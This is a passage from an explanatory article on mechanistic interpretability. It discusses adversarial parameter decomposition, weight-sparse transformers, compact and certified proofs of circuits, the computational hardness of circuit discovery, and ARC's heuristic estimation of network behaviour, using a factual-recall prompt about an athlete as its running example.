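The original probability was 58.6%. The six subcomponents also produced "her" when the researchers replaced "princess" with "lady", which would normally count in favour of a circuit. But the original model also contains parts that support other words, and the six can't suppress these parts when the adversary keeps them. The researchers also used random removals to select a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which failed just as badly.

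Another prompt gives stronger evidence because the researchers also checked the original model. The prompt is an opening angle bracket followed by "u", a comma and "v", and the model closes the bracket with a probability of 54.7%. Removing certain outputs of the second attention layer from the original model lowers this to 1.5%, so the model needs them. If researchers remove the same outputs from the graph and keep only its other subcomponents, the probability stays near 100%, which wrongly suggests that the outputs are unnecessary. The probability falls, to 2.1%, only when they add the adversary.

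Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits probably have this fault. The bracket example supports this, but they didn't test any of those circuits, only ones made from their own subcomponents in one small model. Their safeguard against exploiting noise also does little on a single prompt, because the adversary doesn't have to share its choices with other texts. Some of the drop from 89.5% to almost nothing may therefore come from interference that would never combine like this in practice.

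When run alone, the larger graph gives "her" a probability of 100%, far above the original model's 58.6%, because its subcomponents were selected to predict the word and not to match the model's probability. It would therefore fail a strict test of sufficiency.

### Does it work on larger models?

The most direct challenge so far comes from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which presents a rival method and tests adversarial decomposition on one weight matrix in each of three models. The test gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text that activated another, and the model had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

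| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The rival method learns pieces of a matrix and, at the same time, a feature for each piece, much like a sparse autoencoder's features. Each piece is used only when its feature is active. Training compares the result with the output of that one matrix, rather than measuring the effect on the model's final prediction many layers later. When Cao and colleagues removed pieces of Qwen to suppress a chosen feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. With adversarial decomposition, it was 0.9 times as concentrated, slightly worse than random.

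These results give reason to worry about how the older method scales, but they come from the rival method's developers, who ran the older method on single matrices, whereas its inventors had used it on a whole model. The older method is also sensitive to its settings, several of which need a lot of tuning. The rival method loses part of what made parameter decomposition attractive, because its pieces have to reproduce a matrix's output on ordinary text, but its training doesn't require them to withstand every combination of removals. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the question of whether the pieces match the model's real steps applies here too.

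Another objection is that self-repair can distort the importance measured by removing a part, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes. Working on weights instead of activations doesn't prevent this. The adversary helps because it can remove a backup together with the part the backup would replace, but only if the decomposition has marked both as unimportant.

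One reader also asked whether the method can find only computations that the model uses rarely. Its developers replied that the subcomponents for attending to recent tokens are active almost all the time. They conceded that the method would struggle to separate many computations in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Facts about athletes should not pose this problem, because the model uses them on few texts.

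### Training a model to have few connections

Another way to get simple weights is to train the model to have them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models in which most weights are exactly zero. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites the small circuits from this work as progress. Training starts with an ordinary dense network and gradually lowers the share of weights that can be nonzero, in some models to less than 1%.

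Each neuron in such a model takes input from only a few others, so a researcher might be able to read the rule of a neuron like the Michael-and-Jordan one directly from its weights. In a dense model, the same neuron would have hundreds or thousands of inputs, most of them serving other purposes.

Circuits for a set of simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. The circuits could do the tasks alone, and removing them from the intact model severely damaged its performance. The removal result is particularly useful because many circuits in dense models fail that test. But the tests did not include an adversarial one like the one the six-part circuit for "her" failed, so it is unclear whether these circuits would pass it.

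In July 2026, researchers tested whether a person can understand what a single weight is for in two sparse and two dense transformers. They removed one weight at a time and recorded the texts on which the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short description of those texts, and the researchers checked it on new texts. In the sparse models, between 12% and 31% of weights had a single short description that passed this check. The share was lower in the dense models, and discarding unreliable descriptions widened the gap.

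That result is encouraging for such a strict test, but at least two thirds of the weights in the sparse models still lack such a description. The descriptions also identify when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes to the computation. Removing one weight at a time can also miss a weight's role if other weights compensate for its loss.

Sparse training also takes much more computing power than ordinary training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey. The survey reports that keeping a model interpretable remains difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger sparse models do have a better balance of ability and simplicity than smaller ones, so this limit may rise.

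The bigger problem is that the explanation describes the sparse model rather than the one we wanted to understand. Suppose a sparse model answers "basketball" through one neuron. The 18-layer model could still answer through a gradual lookup spread over several layers, because training a new network produces a new mechanism. OpenAI's researchers try to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", linear maps that translate between their activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a network combining layers from both models still predicts text well. This makes the sparse model a more relevant guide to the dense one, but it is still a trained substitute and may take different steps.

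### What about facts?

Nobody appears to have published a complete trace of a factual prompt, from the words to the answer, that passes adversarial removals. The closest work on facts is the Bryant and Woods experiment, but it locates only the link between name and sport. The "princess" graph comes closest in method, and it resembles the usual account of recall, with enrichment first and extraction later. But "princess" is a single token, so the model never has to combine a first name with a surname, the step that *Fact Finding* couldn't explain.

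Size is part of the difficulty, because a model has to complete a fact correctly before anyone can trace how it does so. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, is large enough to give the correct sports for Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. It is only about twice the size of the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Cao and colleagues have already decomposed all 72 of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices with their own method, though they used the result to study indirect objects and news organisations, not athletes. Pythia 2.8B, which gave the correct sports for 1,500 athletes, is about 40 times the size of the four-layer model. Sparse models may be more limited, because storing facts takes weights, and a model with only tens of millions of weights probably stores the sports of few athletes.

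Decomposing a larger model using only prompts about athletes would take less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest restricting the data this way when researchers care about a narrow topic. But the experiment with two sentences shows that the less text a decomposition has to account for, the more easily it can produce mechanisms the model doesn't use. That risk would be smaller with a thousand athletes and a strong adversary than with two athletes and random removals.

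Even then, we might not be able to explain the early lookup. A decomposition could list one subcomponent that reads "Michael" and another that reads "Jordan", both feeding the same neuron. As with UNPACK, the graph would not show whether the neuron activates only when both names are present. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside neurons, and their early results suggest these interactions are simpler than they might have been.

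## Can an explanation of a prompt be proved correct?

An adversary that fails to break an explanation may not have searched long enough. A proof would rule out every failure within its scope, including those nobody thought to look for. But the theorem has to cover more than one run of the model, since running the model on the Jordan prompt already proves that it gives "basketball" a probability of 65%.

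### What a theorem could cover

One option is to require the circuit and the model to agree on every input vector close to the original. This suits images, since slightly changing the brightness of each pixel gives another possible image. But nearly all vectors close to the embedding of "Jordan" match no token, so a theorem about them would mostly concern inputs that no written prompt can produce.

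Another option is a family of prompts, such as "Fact: X plays the sport of" for every athlete on a list. If the list has 1,000 names, running the model on all of them is enough to prove what it answers. A proof that avoids running every prompt is needed only when the family is too large, for example if X can be any string of ten tokens.

For a single prompt, a set of ablations is more useful. Let x be the Jordan prompt and C a proposed circuit. Let S be the prompts "Fact: X plays the sport of" for 1,000 athletes whose names take up two tokens, as Jordan's does, so that the positions line up. A candidate theorem could then combine sufficiency and necessity:

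- Sufficiency: run the model on x, but give each part outside C the activation it has on some prompt in S, choosing the prompt separately for each part. For every possible choice α, |P(basketball | x, C, α) − 0.65| ≤ 0.05.
- Necessity: give the parts of C the activations they have on any one prompt in S about an athlete who doesn't play basketball, and let the rest of the model run normally on x. "Basketball" is then never the most likely answer.

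The sufficiency condition adapts a definition from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, who certified similar claims for small image classifiers.

Checking necessity takes at most 1,000 runs. Sufficiency is much harder to check, because even with only 100 parts outside the circuit, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, ways to choose their activations. Taking all the activations from the same prompt would reduce this to 1,000 runs, but it could miss parts whose effects cancel out when their activations come from one prompt but disrupt the output when they come from different prompts.

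A single bad choice disproves the theorem. The *Fact Finding* circuit in Pythia would fail a version of it, as Miller and colleagues showed by testing the circuit with another player's activations. A circuit that passed could still have misleading labels, because the theorem doesn't cover labels.

### Proofs that use an explanation

If there are too many cases to run, a proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

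They reverse-engineered one model and found that the others worked the same way. The head at the last position attends more to larger numbers. For example, 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. The head then copies each number in proportion to the attention that number gets, so the model usually outputs the largest.

The theorem in each case is that the model's accuracy over all 16.8 million lists is at least b. The first part of the proof is a general argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this design, never returns a number higher than the model's accuracy. The second part is a record of running that program on the model in question. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof, but the bound it proves is useless.

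| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the values a reader would still have to look up after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Running the model on every list assumes no structure, so the reader would have to look up a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million lists.

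The 34-million-step proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. For the list 12, 50, 31, 20, it is enough to check lists made up of 50, 20 and 12, and lists made up of 50, 20 and 31, always with 20 at the end. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. But it can get the original right while getting some of these wrong, which is one reason the proven accuracy is below the true accuracy.

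The shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends on a number's size and barely on the last number in the list. They can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the worst. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, which means giving whatever the explanation leaves out the value that would do the most harm. The adversary in parameter decomposition searches for such values, but a proof must guarantee a limit on the harm they can do.

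#### The averaging trick

Suppose the right answer's lead over a rival is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number in the list. If that number is 40, the first term is 5 and the second is −3 or −4, depending on the rest of the list. If it is 50, the first term is −5 and the second is 6 or 7. A crude proof adds the worst value of each term, −5 and −4, so it guarantees only that the lead is at least −9, even though those two values never occur together.

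A better proof moves the average of the second term, which is −3.5 in one case and 6.5 in the other, into the first. The first term is then 1.5 in both cases, and what remains of the second is at worst −0.5, so the lead is at least 1. This works because the second term depends mainly on the largest number, as the researchers learned by studying the model. The change raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% on average.

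#### Grading explanations by their proofs

Among the 151 models, proofs of the same length generally gave higher bounds for those that fit the size-based account of attention better. A bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations found by any other method, and cites further work on such proofs from 2024 and 2025.

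This grade partly measures how good the researchers are at writing proofs. The averaging trick doubled the bound without changing the model or its mechanism. A high bound is good evidence for an explanation, but a low one could mean that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found the right inequality.

### How small errors ruin a proof

Suppose an explanation of the Jordan prompt describes 100 parts of the model, and each description introduces an error of up to 0.1 points in the lead of "basketball" over "football". If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their total will typically be no more than about 1 point, but in the worst case it is 10 points. With a lead of 2 points, the explanation is probably fine, but a proof based only on the maximum size of each error can't rule out "football".

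Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a model with a single layer. Simplifying each of the matrices that produce the attention scores caused only small errors, but the worst-case limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy they could prove was useless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that made the proof longer.

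They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would probably be much worse in a model with 18 layers, where each layer can also amplify the errors of earlier ones. The small transformers also lacked MLP layers, where the lookup of Jordan's sport takes place.

### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a leading neural network verifier, for their proofs. It calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a region of inputs. They connect a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether any input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

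They can certify ablations in a similar way. In this case, the circuit and the full network get different inputs, and the full network's activations replace everything outside the circuit. A certificate covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region that could supply these replacements.

The networks classify small images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. For each network, Hadad and colleagues started with the full network and removed one neuron or image filter at a time, undoing the removal if the circuit no longer passed. They ran this search once with the verifier and once with an ordinary check on sampled inputs.

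| Image set | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold over the whole region, because the search rejects any that don't. On average they needed only one to three more parts than the sampled circuits, which therefore seem to have been incomplete rather than completely wrong. Circuits that researchers tested with zero or average activations also did poorly, with only 33% to 63% meeting the standard for a whole region of replacement activations.

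Sampling took less than a second per circuit. Hadad and colleagues tested no language models, and they acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

#### What counts as minimal

Removing parts one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it is not. If two parts cancel each other out, as subcomponents C and D did in the earlier example, each looks necessary when removed alone, but removing both changes nothing.

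Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions that guarantee this property. One is that the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. This is a strong requirement, since the activations in a real network depend on one another.

The search for the smallest faithful circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the earlier backup example, paths A and B form a blocking set because a circuit needs at least one of them. Any faithful circuit must be at least as large as the smallest collection of parts that includes a member of every known blocking set. Some circuits from the simpler search were exactly this size, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

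### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A verifier can check a proposed circuit only after someone has found it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how the difficulty of various circuit searches grows with network size. Its results are for networks made up only of MLP layers, with single neurons as the parts.

| Task | Difficulty |
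|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that gives the same output on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Confirm that removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output on one input | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small |
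| Find a sufficient circuit, of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time |

For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed answer is quick (here, it takes a single run of the circuit), but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time for every network unless P equals NP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every possible input. The candidate theorem for the Jordan prompt resembles these harder problems because, although it concerns only one prompt, the circuit has to work for every choice of replacement activations.

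Finding even a nearly minimal circuit is hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues show that, again under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks.

The last task in the table is easy because it requires only one neuron in the circuit to be essential. The circuit fails with no neurons and works with all of them, so if neurons are added one at a time, in any order, at some point adding one turns failure into success. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point. For the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five MLP layers from *Fact Finding*, this would take about 16 runs. The neurons added up to that point form a sufficient circuit in which the last one is essential, but the others may include thousands of useless ones.

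Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods, which remove one part at a time, are mostly solving this easy problem. This would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

#### What this means for one trained model

The hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't show that any particular network is difficult. Training may have given the 18-layer model a structure that makes its circuits for the Jordan prompt easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it.

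NP-complete problems are also often solvable in practice. Programs for solving logic puzzles handle many large cases well, and the researchers suggest translating circuit searches into such puzzles. A small search can be exhaustive. If a researcher suspects that ten heads back each other up on the Jordan prompt, there are only 1,024 combinations to test.

An explanation also doesn't need to use the smallest circuit. One with 160 parts is hardly worse than one with 150, as long as both are faithful. The results are a good reason to distrust claims that an automatic search has found *the* minimal circuit, but they don't justify giving up on explaining one completion.

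### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now tries to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights without requiring a proof. Its estimates rest on assumptions, for example that two quantities are independent, and researchers revise these assumptions when someone points out structure that contradicts them.

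ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls such estimates mechanistic. The basic rule is never to assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a researcher tries 100 of the 10^300 choices of activations in the candidate theorem and the circuit passes every time. With sampling, the researcher would infer that failures are uncommon. For a mechanistic estimate, the researcher can't infer this from the 100 passes and has to derive the failure rate from how the parts work.

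This can be useful when failures are rare. If a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, multiplying those probabilities gives a failure rate of one in 10^18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one failure.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed explaining networks by modelling how their activations are distributed, for example with a bell curve for each layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) got a more precise version of this method to work in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They describe each layer by the averages, variances and correlations of its activations, plus higher-order statistics called cumulants, and calculate these from the same statistics for the previous layer. If a ReLU neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and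 standard deviation 1, one can calculate without running any inputs that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

They tested this on networks 256 neurons wide with random weights. For the same amount of computation, their method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

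The method's most impressive results are for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero.

#### Trained networks are harder

All of these successes involve random weights, whereas everything the 18-layer model has learned about Jordan is in the structure that training added. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and give it to the estimator as advice. One of ARC's researchers wrote in 2026 that they did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

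ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, shows how early this work is. ARC studied three of the networks closely and fully understood the smallest but not the largest. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of that work, the largest has just 432 parameters, and estimating its accuracy mechanistically as well as sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

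*Low probability estimation* reports that, for transformers with one to four layers, methods based on a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than more sophisticated methods that treat the model as a black box. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The director adds that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple maths problems.

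Even if ARC succeeded completely, a person might not be able to use its explanation of the Jordan prompt. ARC expects that its explanations may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, since only an algorithm has to use them. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher also doubts that a method designed to explain a model's overall performance would reliably cover behaviour that hardly affects that performance.

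### Is proof the wrong standard?

The case against proof is strongest for large models. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, even if that combination never occurs, so a correct explanation can fail to give a useful bound. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. A proof also doesn't always provide understanding, since running the model on every list gives the tightest bound but no insight into how the model works.

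Whether a theorem holds also depends on choices that the model doesn't determine. The candidate theorem could be true for a tolerance of 0.05 and false for 0.04, or true for 1,000 athletes and false once the list includes a musician. Mixing activations from many prompts may create states that the model never otherwise reaches, and a failure there would be weak evidence about how it completes the Jordan prompt.

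But bad explanations have repeatedly passed weaker tests. In each of Hadad and colleagues' four image sets, more than half of the circuits that passed the check on sampled inputs did not hold across the whole region. The six-part circuit for "her" passed the test with random removals but failed with adversarial ones, and the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 well only on average.

These failures are a good argument for stricter tests, but not necessarily for proofs. The adversary revealed a flaw in the circuit for "her" without a proof, by finding one harmful set of removals. Researchers could test the candidate theorem in the same way, by searching among the 10^300 choices for one that pushes the probability of "basketball" outside the 60% to 70% range. If they found one, they would still need to check whether the model ever produces a similar mixture of activations. If they didn't, the theorem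 would remain unproved, but the circuit would have passed a much harder test than most published circuits have undergone.
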